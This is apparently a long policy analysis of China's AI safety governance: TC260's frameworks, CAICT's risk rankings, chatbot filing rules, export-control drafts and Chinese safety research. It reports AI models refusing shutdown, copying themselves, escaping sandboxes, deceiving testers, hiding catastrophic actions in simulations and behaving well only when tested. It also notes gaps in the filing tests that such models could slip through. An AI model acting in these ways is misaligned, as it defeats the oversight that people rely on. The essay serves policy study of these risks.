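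### Two words about human survival

In 2024, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. In 2026 it added risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) to the same sentence. The phrase had already appeared in version 2.0 of the framework, in a passage on trustworthy applications of AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025).

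"Survival and development" is a stock pair in Chinese official writing, where "survival" can mean little more than subsistence, so the phrase alone is weak evidence that the drafters were thinking of extinction. Experts who explained version 2.0 on the CAC's website were clearer. One wrote that the new principle was meant to guard against a loss of control that would threaten human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose", according to NDTV.

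Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory also wrote a commentary for the site. China Daily reports that Wang saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang thought the Framework should protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote in a separate commentary that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. His two examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

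By Alice Miller's rule, these commentaries represent their authors' views, and Wang works for the lab of Zhou Bowen, who had been calling for more work on safety since 2024. But the CAC did not have to publish them, so its officials were evidently content for Chinese companies to read that the Framework was partly about human survival.

Version 3.0 also refers to "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) in its opening statement of principles, and calls for people to "actively study" guidelines for dealing with them that everyone can agree on. This is a weak commitment, and the same statement makes promoting AI innovation the first priority, as version 1.0 did.

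### Countermeasures

The framework pairs each group of risks with technical measures, which are often weaker than the warnings. For weapons, the 2024 version had two fairly concrete measures. Developers should keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data, and should get better at tracing who ends up using their systems and for what.

The framework contained almost no measures against loss of control. The drafters had classed it as an ethical risk, and the framework listed only two measures for ethical risks: developers were to filter data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI systems in government and critical infrastructure were to have emergency controls. Neither measure would do much to stop a model that was copying itself to other servers.

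TC260 makes a more useful proposal later in the 2024 document, to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold. Chinese and Western scientists had asked for something similar in Beijing six months earlier, as part of their red lines. TC260 did not set the threshold or say who would keep the register.

Version 2.0 added the circuit breakers and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, the first of which is that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. It also refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to weapons. That phrase is about people losing control of dangerous information, so it doesn't count as a mention of losing control of AI.

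Their response to misuse of open-weight models was less substantial. They warned that criminals could easily use these models to train malicious ones, but proposed only that developers assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. Version 3.0 describes the problem better, acknowledging that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can then repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can't inspect the rules the developer has built in.

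Version 3.0's most detailed measures are for agents. According to OhmyNews, an appendix would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and would require a person to approve risky operations. When an organization retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running. OhmyNews compares these measures to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. They are sensible precautions against an agent that oversteps its task, and would also make it harder for a model to gather power.

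Framework 3.0 relies mainly on testing, although it also describes models that cheat on tests. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that companies would assess themselves, third parties would check the results, and regulators would do spot checks, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on"). Li also wants the tests to change as the technology does. But a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass all three checks. CAICT's January report discusses possible remedies, including tests disguised as ordinary work, and credits them to researchers abroad.

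In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's data and technology support centre, listed the gaps in current testing. He wants regular professional tests for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. He did not mention deception or hidden abilities. The interview was short, but it suggests that officials expect to work first on problems they already know how to test for.

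### Content, data and American export controls

By a rough count, one of the 26 risks in version 1.0 of the Framework is about AI escaping control. Nine concern data or content, including leaks, poisoned training data, fake news and "cognitive warfare". Another three concern people who use AI for hacking, crime or weapons. The rest are mostly technical faults, attacks on AI systems and effects on society, such as discrimination.

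Concordia AI credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". That description is fair compared with earlier Chinese documents, most of which ignored the subject, but only two of its 26 entries clearly describe a possible catastrophe.

The proportions had not changed much by 2026. Seven of the 17 inherent risks in Version 3.0 are about data, and one is about models that disobey or deceive. OhmyNews reported that the document also includes cognitive warfare, damage to cultural diversity and threats to ideological security. Much of the document supports the view that Beijing mainly wants to control information.

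The official frameworks also lend some support to the view that Beijing mainly wants chips. Since 2024 they have classed export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, because "certain countries" might cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Unlike bias in a model, an American decision to stop selling chips is not a property of the technology. According to OhmyNews, the 2026 principles for trustworthy AI also include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

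### How CAICT ranks loss of control

TC260 does not say which of its risks matters most. CAICT offered a way to decide in a 58-page report on 24 November 2025, two months after version 2.0. It scores risks on three things: how much harm they would do, how likely they are, and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI summarizes the results:

| Priority | Type of risk | Harm | Likelihood | Maturity |
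|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Serious risks that current systems already show (no examples) | High | High | Not specified |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High |
| Medium to low | Self-aware AGI and loss of control | Very high | Low in the near term | Low |
| Low | Experimental applications, or threats of limited scope | Limited | Not specified | Early stage |

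A leak of customer data therefore ranks above losing control of AGI. CAICT accepts that loss of control would do far more harm, but ranks it lower because it is unlikely soon and the technology is immature. These reasons overlap, since a technology that barely exists is unlikely to do harm, so if CAICT counts both, it is partly double-counting.

The ranking also depends on how much weight very large harms get. If loss of control had one chance in 10,000 of killing 100 million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, which is much worse than an almost certain leak of customer records. CAICT does not seem to multiply harm by likelihood in this way.

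CAICT's approach is defensible because it was ranking priorities for governance, and regulators have limited staff. They can order a company to fix a leak today, but AGI does not exist and nobody knows how to inspect it. CAICT also wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

The low estimate of likelihood is harder to defend, because CAICT wrote in its January 2026 report that organizations find it difficult to calculate the probability of some incidents, including the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons. If so, they will find it even harder to estimate the probability of losing control of a future system. CAICT also described the refused shutdowns and the deception as problems that more capable models had already caused.

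CAICT's top priority group includes serious risks that already appear in current systems. The break-in at Hugging Face was an example of such a risk, so by CAICT's own criteria the priority of some of these risks should have risen since. But CAICT gave its low ranking to self-aware AGI, which is closer to what TC260 described in 2024 than to the task-driven models of version 3.0. An official could consider disobedient agents an urgent problem and still consistently believe that self-aware machines are a distant prospect.

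CAICT's testing had already narrowed before it published the ranking. In April 2024 its safety benchmark included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination. Hallucination deters business customers, and the January report is largely about removing obstacles to the use of AI in industry, so CAICT seems to be following the industry ministry's interests.

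### AI and chemical weapons in the arms control white paper

The biggest gap in CAICT's November report is that it does not discuss weapons of mass destruction. The omission is odd because CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about them in July. Three days after the report came out, the State Council Information Office, which speaks for the central government, described the risks of combining AI with dual-use (civilian and military) chemicals as "increasingly prominent" in a white paper on arms control.

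Concordia AI thinks this was the first policy document directly from the central government to draw attention to the combination. The white paper therefore carries more authority than the Framework, although TC260 had covered a much wider range of weapons a year earlier. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters do not mention dangers from AI, but it does discuss military AI and calls for weapon systems to stay under human control.

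Biological weapons are arguably a greater danger than chemical ones, because a disease can spread by itself. Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may have singled out chemicals to publicize a workshop on AI and chemical safety, which China had just co-hosted with the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. If so, the passage is evidence that diplomats had found a useful subject, but it doesn't show that the government had ranked chemicals as the greatest danger.

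A third report that month had different priorities again. Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the group of about 40 experts who wrote it for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes. They warned of "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development", almost the same phrase as in the Framework. They also wanted international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and withdrawing models. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

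### TC260's report on agents

In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents. The report divides an agent's work into perceiving, planning, remembering and acting, identifies 11 threats that could arise in these activities, and proposes measures against each one. Concordia AI found that most of the threats are practical problems for any company that uses agents now, such as leaks, unauthorized use of software tools, and failures that set off others.

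A few of the measures would also help against loss of control, such as limits on what an agent may do by itself and ways for people to intervene while it is running. But an engineer could want both just to stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, so they don't show that the drafters feared anything worse.

The report probably influenced version 3.0, which came out a few months later and sorts the risks of agents in a similar way, by permissions, planning, tool use and memory. The report also proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, including standards for testing agents and for agents that work together. By September, China had begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Some of the Framework's warnings about loss of control could therefore become binding, most likely through standards for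 agents.

### What a non-binding list proves

TC260 can easily add a risk to the Framework without removing another, whereas a regulator with a fixed budget has to neglect one problem to work on another. The inclusion of loss of control is therefore good evidence that experts close to the CAC think the risk is real and that the CAC does not mind their saying so, but poor evidence of its priority. CAICT's ranking is better evidence of priority because placing one risk higher means placing another lower, though CAICT speaks only for itself.

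The changes between versions are better evidence than any single version. Public attention might explain the first mention, which came less than two years after ChatGPT. It less easily explains why the drafters returned to the subject twice and made it more prominent and specific each time. They could have dropped it, as TC260 dropped the long-term risks when it turned its February 2024 document into a national standard.

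But TC260 has been much less consistent outside the Framework. A week after version 2.0 came out, it published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, which Concordia AI says do not explicitly address frontier risks. The guidelines would have been an obvious place to explain what a company should do about loss of control if the committee had regarded it as an urgent danger.

The Framework is also useful in diplomacy. On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 appeared, Guo Jiakun cited it when a reporter asked about American warnings, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). TC260 publishes an official English translation of each version, so it clearly expects foreign readers.

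Sheehan and Singer still think, with good reason, that the main audience is Chinese. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week and China used that meeting to promote a different AI initiative. Version 1.0 had also led to domestic standards. Those on labelling came early, which suggests that the risks labelling addresses mattered most to regulators at the time.

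The Framework also does not represent the view of the whole government. The day before TC260 published version 3.0, which warns about models that refuse to shut down, the minister of state security published a list of six risks that did not include loss of control. A guest on ChinaTalk said in May 2026 that Chinese leaders had opened AI safety for discussion but had not made up their minds about it. Xi's speech in July made the subject more prominent but did not settle which list officials should follow.

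Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law expects version 3.0 to have practical effects even though it is not mandatory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he describes it as a benchmark that regulators may use when they oversee companies. The framework could matter most after an accident. If a Chinese model hid a dangerous ability from its testers, its developer could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable, because the CAC's standards committee had described that risk in September 2026.

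## What Chinese law and new institutions require of developers

The Framework is not legally binding, but Chinese AI companies do have other duties that are. By December 2026, there was little sign that official concern about dangerous AI had changed those duties. Most of the rules concern the content AI produces for the public. Dangerous capabilities appear mainly in guidelines and in a draft list of export controls.

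### From news feeds to agents

The security assessment at the centre of the system predates China's AI rules. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence Comparative Guide*, a legal overview, traces it to a 2018 regulation on online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", roughly any service people can use to spread opinions or organise. That regulation mainly dealt with online content, and the AI rules that reused its assessment kept that focus.

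| Rule | Date | Main demands on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Register influential algorithms, promote approved content, respect couriers' rights |
| Deepfakes ("deep synthesis") | In force January 2023 | Label synthetic content conspicuously |
| Generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Assess a public service's security and file it with the CAC; use lawful training data |
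| Labelling of AI content | In force September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force January 2026 | Nothing new |
| AI ethics review (trial) | Issued April 2026 | Have a committee review AI projects before they proceed |
| Agents (guidelines) | Issued May 2026 | Be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour |
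| Companion services | In force July 2026 | Intervene when a user is in crisis; offer no virtual partners to minors |

The CAC has twice softened a major draft before making it binding. Singer and colleagues point out that the draft measures on generative AI were more restrictive than the final version, which gave equal emphasis to development and safety/security. The draft rule on companion services required a human to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. It also exempts tutoring bots and office assistants. Concordia AI thinks the CAC dropped what companies would have struggled to do at scale.

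Protections for children became stricter over the same months. The final rule requires parental consent for users under 14 and bans virtual partners and family members for all minors. The public can easily picture children, like couriers, as victims. A rule about models that copy themselves would face the same industry lobbying without that public sympathy.

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has little direct effect because it is in a chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do. The state will fund research, supply data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* adds that the article gives later AI regulations a basis in national law, which may prove to be its main use.

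The agent guidelines come closest to the concerns of frontier safety researchers. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the CAC and other agencies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, and want users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Given the other risks listed, the phrase probably means an agent that goes beyond its instructions rather than a machine that seizes power. It is unclear what happens to a company that ignores the guidelines.

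The ethics rule, issued by the industry ministry and nine other bodies, affects laboratories most directly because it covers universities and research institutes as well as companies and applies before a project goes ahead. According to the summary accompanying CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, ethics committees must confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the Party-led social order. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* ("Key developments in China's AI governance in 2025"), the draft listed three kinds: systems that merge humans and machines, systems that steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems.

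A lab could argue that training a very capable general-purpose model fits none of those three descriptions. The first reviewers would also be sympathetic to the lab, since it appoints its own committee or hires a service centre. The ministries did tighten the final text by deleting a phrase that had required committees only "where conditions permit" and by barring a service centre from carrying out both reviews of the same project.

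### One chatbot's route to the public

China's generative AI measures apply to companies that provide AI services, but not to developers that only do research or publish their models' weights for others to download. A 2025 article in *Science* by leading Chinese AI lawyers, with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explains these exemptions, according to Concordia AI. The lawyers considered them good for innovation but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, because people could misuse open ones in extreme ways.

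The start-up then decides to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, so it must assess the service and file it. It starts with its own tests, which largely follow TC260's technical document of February 2024. Staff sample the training data for illegal material. They build the bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them, and check that at least 90% of the chatbot's answers are acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

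Another test checks whether a chatbot refuses too much. The start-up draws questions that the chatbot ought to answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of them. A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions, and has to teach it acceptable answers instead.

The start-up sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, and officials can test the chatbot with their own questions before it goes on the public list of filed services. Although the process is called "filing", it is a licensing power because a company that fails cannot lawfully launch.

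Suppose the model has two abilities its makers haven't noticed. It can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and it copies itself to another server when it detects a plan to shut it down.

The filing might catch a crude version of the first ability, because a chatbot that supplies a recipe when a tester asks for one has given an unacceptable answer. But a chatbot that refuses the direct request passes, even if a common trick gets around the refusal, and nobody has to measure how much its help would improve an amateur's chances. The second ability, copying itself, would almost certainly go unnoticed, because the tests examine only what a chatbot writes. To detect it, testers would have to give the model tools and a simulated computer network and watch what it does. Shanghai AI Laboratory has built such a test, but the filing does not require it.

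Capability also carries little weight in determining which services must be reassessed. According to Picozza (2026), in *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*, the draft rule on companion services required a new assessment after a major technical change, or once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Audience size is a sensible measure of risk for propaganda or addiction, but a poor one for weapon recipes, because only one user needs to obtain the recipe.

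If the start-up published its model's weights and never ran a chatbot, even these tests would not apply. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, law scholars at Tongji University, say that China lacks adequate ways to assess open models or track their spread. Concordia AI reports that they want a permanent centre to assess the risks of such models. They do not think the need is urgent yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly make it so.

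### What regulators punish

The first phase of the CAC's 2025 national campaign against AI misuse targeted unfiled models. By June, platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 posts and 2,700 agents under the guidance of the city's internet regulator. The regulator also summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with virtual characters, because the characters produced vulgar content. According to Mondaq, local penalties across the country mostly concerned content and missing filings.

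People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* reports that two people in Shanghai received prison sentences of four years and 18 months for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit. Both have appealed. In 2026 the CAC began another campaign, under which unfiled large models face removal, according to a digest by the law firm Jincheng Tongda.

Unlike many governments, Chinese regulators are able and willing to take a model off the market. None of these cases was about a model's capabilities. The newest proposals have the same emphasis. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft rules that would bar AI companies from generating content that endangers national security or departs from mainstream values. etnet reports that a company could ask for reduced liability if it had obeyed the law and taken reasonable measures. If passing today's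 tests counts as reasonable, a developer could be in a strong legal position after a disaster caused by a risk the tests were never meant to detect.

### Emergencies and exports

TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies cover three kinds of incident (harmful content, compromised data, and attacks on AI systems) and sort them into four levels of severity. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the second highest. Providers must immediately alert the authorities to incidents at the third level or above if the incidents occur five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users, or could harm society.

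These categories fit the break-in at Hugging Face badly. If a Chinese lab's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, the victim could report a cyberattack, but the lab would find no category for an AI system that attacks others on its own initiative. If the model was unreleased, the lab might not count as a provider. Companies that follow the guidelines must still form response teams, hold drills and know whom to call, which would help in any emergency.

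On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries described dangerous AI much more directly, in a proposal to ban the export of AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes and replicating itself. The proposed criteria, listed in Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, would also require an export licence for frontier models that have at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10^26 operations in training, or rank in the top ten of a major leaderboard. TC260's 2024 proposal to register powerful models included no such numerical thresholds.

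The draft covers only exports. As written, it would bar a Chinese company from selling a self-replicating model to a customer in Singapore, but not from running the same model in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that the controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control". But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the same export catalogue as a toolbox for exploiting other countries' dependence on Chinese technology, and most recent additions had concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries. The proposal is therefore weak evidence of concern about safety, though it does weaken the excuse that officials cannot define dangerous capabilities in a legal text.

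### The AI law that has not arrived

In 2023 and 2024, the State Council listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. In 2025 it replaced that entry with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for the sound development of AI, as law professor Zhang Linghan noted in a commentary quoted by Geopolitechs. The legislature kept AI legislation on its own work plans for 2025 and 2026. According to Legal 500, no official draft has appeared.

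Officials sounded keener on AI legislation in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on it (Xinhua, *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026). By May a vice minister was calling comprehensive AI legislation a priority for the year (Global Times, *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026). On 31 July a spokesman for the state planning agency, Jiang Yi, said that China would speed up work on the AI law itself, the technology site IT Home reported. Weeks later, however, a foreign ministry official at a UN meeting again described the legislative work as "research".

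Wang Ruomeng, another official at the planning agency, gave the fullest preview on 3 November. Wang promised safety standards covering models from development to use, and said that developers must disclose safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* ("China plans to issue standards on AI management"), a Vietnamese report, presents the plan as one of the most complete attempts to prevent loss of control, which goes further than the remarks it attributes to Wang. Still, standards for the development stage could fill the largest gap in the present rules, which barely cover a model before the public can use it.

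Wang also promised transition periods, trial schemes for each industry and continued support for open models. One would expect such promises from an agency responsible for growth, and a law it helps to write will probably promote AI at least as much as restrain it.

Scholars have been filling the gap with their own draft laws. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first in 2023. In *Forum*, an expert discussion of that draft, Webster and Zhou called its link to any eventual law uncertain but treated it as an early sign of what influential thinkers wanted. A later version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, proposes risk-based licensing. The names on it include Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Hong Yanqing, who later wrote that the Framework had brought existential risks into policy.

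The rival 2024 draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang and Yang), sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. It would also help developers by letting them train on copyrighted work in most cases.

Both groups gave extreme risks more attention in spring 2026. Zhou Hui's institute outlined a version 4.0 that would require developers to monitor, assess and use technical measures to prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures, and would extend those duties to agents. Zhang Linghan's university called for frontier safety standards, warning systems and accountability for extreme risks. A third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page "basic law" that bans some uses, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and leaves most of the detail to later regulations.

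In April two articles in state media argued that China was not ready for a unified AI law, because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. Experts kept drafting one anyway, and Concordia AI was covering their drafts again in mid-October. The drafts show that China's leading AI lawyers now consider loss of control a proper subject for legislation. Lawmakers may adopt the sections on data and copyright but leave out the one on loss of control, much as TC260 dropped long-term risks from its national standard.

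### A committee that writes tests and an institute that runs none

TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. A group that also handled quantum computing had previously done most of this work. Zhou Bowen chairs WG9, and his deputies come from state testing bodies, so its members know how to run the evaluations that the filing process lacks.

TC260's priorities for 2026 were more ordinary than its chairman's speeches. They were grading AI applications by risk, measuring the maturity of companies' AI security, companion services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Only agents have an obvious connection to loss of control, and the list doesn't include weapons. According to China Briefing, a draft of the grading standard covers physical safety, influence over people's thinking and ethical harms as well as cybersecurity. Concordia AI, which has since joined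 WG9 and so has an interest in its success, suggested watching for an updated plan of all the standards the group intends to write.

CAICT's safety benchmark goes further. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these areas. CAICT also publishes results without naming the models, which protects the companies from embarrassment but means customers can't use the results to avoid a bad model.

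Foreigners expected the China AI Safety and Development Association to do this testing. The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute spread after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their own. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The association emerged in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

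Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The association is centred on Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number. Its most unusual member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that helps run trade associations, including the one for semiconductors. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industry among so many people concerned about safety.

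The association represents China abroad and advises the government at home. The document it presented in Paris called for warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", which is stronger than anything in China's binding rules. The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order.

Several things explain why the network does no testing. Forming a network let the government avoid choosing between the rival bids. Some members already ran evaluations and would have had little reason to hand them over. The launch also came weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model had delighted the leadership, a poor time to propose new checks on Chinese labs. And if officials mainly wanted to join international discussions, as Singer and colleagues believe, a network of respected professors was enough.

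The British institute cannot order a company to withhold a model, but in early 2025 it had about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Its testers have since found flaws that developers missed, including Kimi K3's escape from a sandbox. In China, the CAC can block a model but does not check for such behaviour, and the association that discusses such behaviour abroad can neither check for it nor block a model.

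### How much of the oversight system exists

Since 2023, a Chinese agency has had the power to hold back a model, which is half of what the plenum clause would reasonably require. But China still does not make developers test for dangers beyond banned content and ordinary consumer harms. Even the minister of state security seems to regard the system as unfinished. Etnet reported that in September 2026 he was still asking for a platform to supervise AI safety/security.

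Many Chinese lawyers would say that China normally makes technology law in stages. Regulators try out guidelines and standards, write narrow rules for particular problems, and leave a national law until last. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* defends this order, arguing that risks differ widely between industries and that courts and local trials produce useful experience. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told People's Daily that trying to write perfect rules early in a technology's life was unrealistic and could stifle it.

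The labelling of AI content is their best example of a voluntary standard becoming binding. TC260 issued a practice guide in August 2023, the CAC issued binding measures in March 2025, and companies had to comply from that September. Voluntary standards can also gain legal force through the courts. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on AI disputes, written on the premise that China has no AI law, as National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* explains. Judges deciding whether an AI product is defective should now consider, among other things, whether it meets national and industry standards. Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI* says this part concerns physical products, so it would help someone injured by a driverless car more than someone harmed by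 a chatbot.

China has many AI standards to build on. The industry ministry counted nearly 200 "key" ones by August 2026, according to Yan (闫, 2026), in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*. The number alone is not reassuring about safety, since a standard for factory software counts as much as one for dangerous capabilities.

The history of the chatbot rules weakens the defence more seriously. China's binding measures on generative AI took effect nine months after ChatGPT appeared, and TC260's detailed tests followed in February 2024. The CAC was concerned that chatbots might produce unacceptable statements about the Party, so it made the law first and worked out the standards afterwards. But it named loss of control as a risk in September 2024 and had still not required a test for it more than two years later.

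Part of that difference is technical. Officials had decades of practice at judging content, but nobody yet has a reliable test for a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being observed. A compulsory test that such a model could pass might make people less careful. This difficulty does not justify leaving out weapons risks, because foreign institutes already test whether models help with biological and chemical attacks. The CAC could add such questions to the existing filing without a new law.

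AI agents will be the next test of the standards-first argument, because China was drafting a mandatory safety standard for them in September 2026. If the standard moves at the pace of the labelling rules, it would bind companies by about autumn 2028, a year before the plenum's deadline.

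## Safety research and the practice of Chinese AI companies

Until a mandatory standard takes effect, Chinese developers mostly decide for themselves how to test a model for dangerous abilities and whether to publish the results. They can draw on a growing body of Chinese research. By late 2026 a few were doing more than the law required, but most still told the public very little.

### Counting the research

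Concordia AI keeps the main database of Chinese AI safety papers. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that, for a total of about 130.

The total depends heavily on what counts as a safety paper. Concordia AI included papers and preprints with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, but only if they dealt with large models or with AI for scientific research. This left out many safety papers on smaller models and made interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, look rarer than it was, because much of that work uses small models. But the database does include papers on watermarks and deepfake detection, which have little to do with catastrophic risks.

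To find the main research groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guide the work. A group qualified if one such person had at least three papers in the database. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, along with a few company teams and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The previous list, from October 2023, had 13 groups, but its criteria were much looser. Eight of the 11 had a leading researcher with a major honour, such as a best-paper nomination. Those honours show that good scientists had taken up the subject, though most had won them for other work.

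Alignment was the most popular topic. Researchers were also starting to test for "power-seeking" and for help with chemical and biological weapons, whereas earlier evaluations had mostly covered toxic language, bias and banned content.

By early 2025 some Chinese papers dealt directly with loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes one whose senior authors include Xu Wei of Tsinghua University. His team ran 14,400 trials in which 12 leading models made decisions in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions unprompted and then tried to cover them up. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. Researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were working on scalable oversight. The Alibaba team had two strong models debate each other so that a weaker one could learn to supervise them. The academy's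 team asked people to judge critiques of an AI's answers rather than the answers themselves. This was often easier, but current models were poor at criticizing their own work.

Technical safety research was still growing in October 2026, according to ChinaTalk, and Shanghai AI Laboratory accounted for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database. The growth is good evidence that Chinese scientists take safety seriously, but weaker evidence that companies do, since a lab can let its staff publish on safety and still release untested models.

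### Red lines and yellow lines

In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is more useful than TC260's separate Framework to someone deciding whether to release a model because, unlike TC260's, it sets thresholds and specifies what a developer should do on reaching them. It builds on Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law".

The researchers tested models in seven areas:

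- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that AI systems carry out without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Each area has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who gets access. Above the red line, development or release should stop.

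None of the models in the first tests crossed a red line, though some were in the yellow zone. In a later round the researchers added 17 more complex hacking scenarios and began to study agents that gather new tools and memories as they work. They also found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects when false material made up only 1–5% of its training data.

The framework is not binding, so a developer can ignore results it dislikes. But DeepSeek's first public risk policy, in December 2026, referred to the red-line categories in version 2.0, so at least one leading company has used the framework.

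### How models behave in tests

Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors Chinese and foreign models for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It gives each model a Risk Index based on its dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards. A very capable model can therefore get a low index if its safeguards are strong, as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently did in the first results. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the LessWrong post that presented those results, reported that the highest index for any model had risen within a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

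In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers have long trained models to refuse bad requests but have much less practice training agents not to cut corners on harmless tasks. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, Concordia AI reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changing a test can itself change the scores, so the jump may overstate how much more dangerous the models had become.

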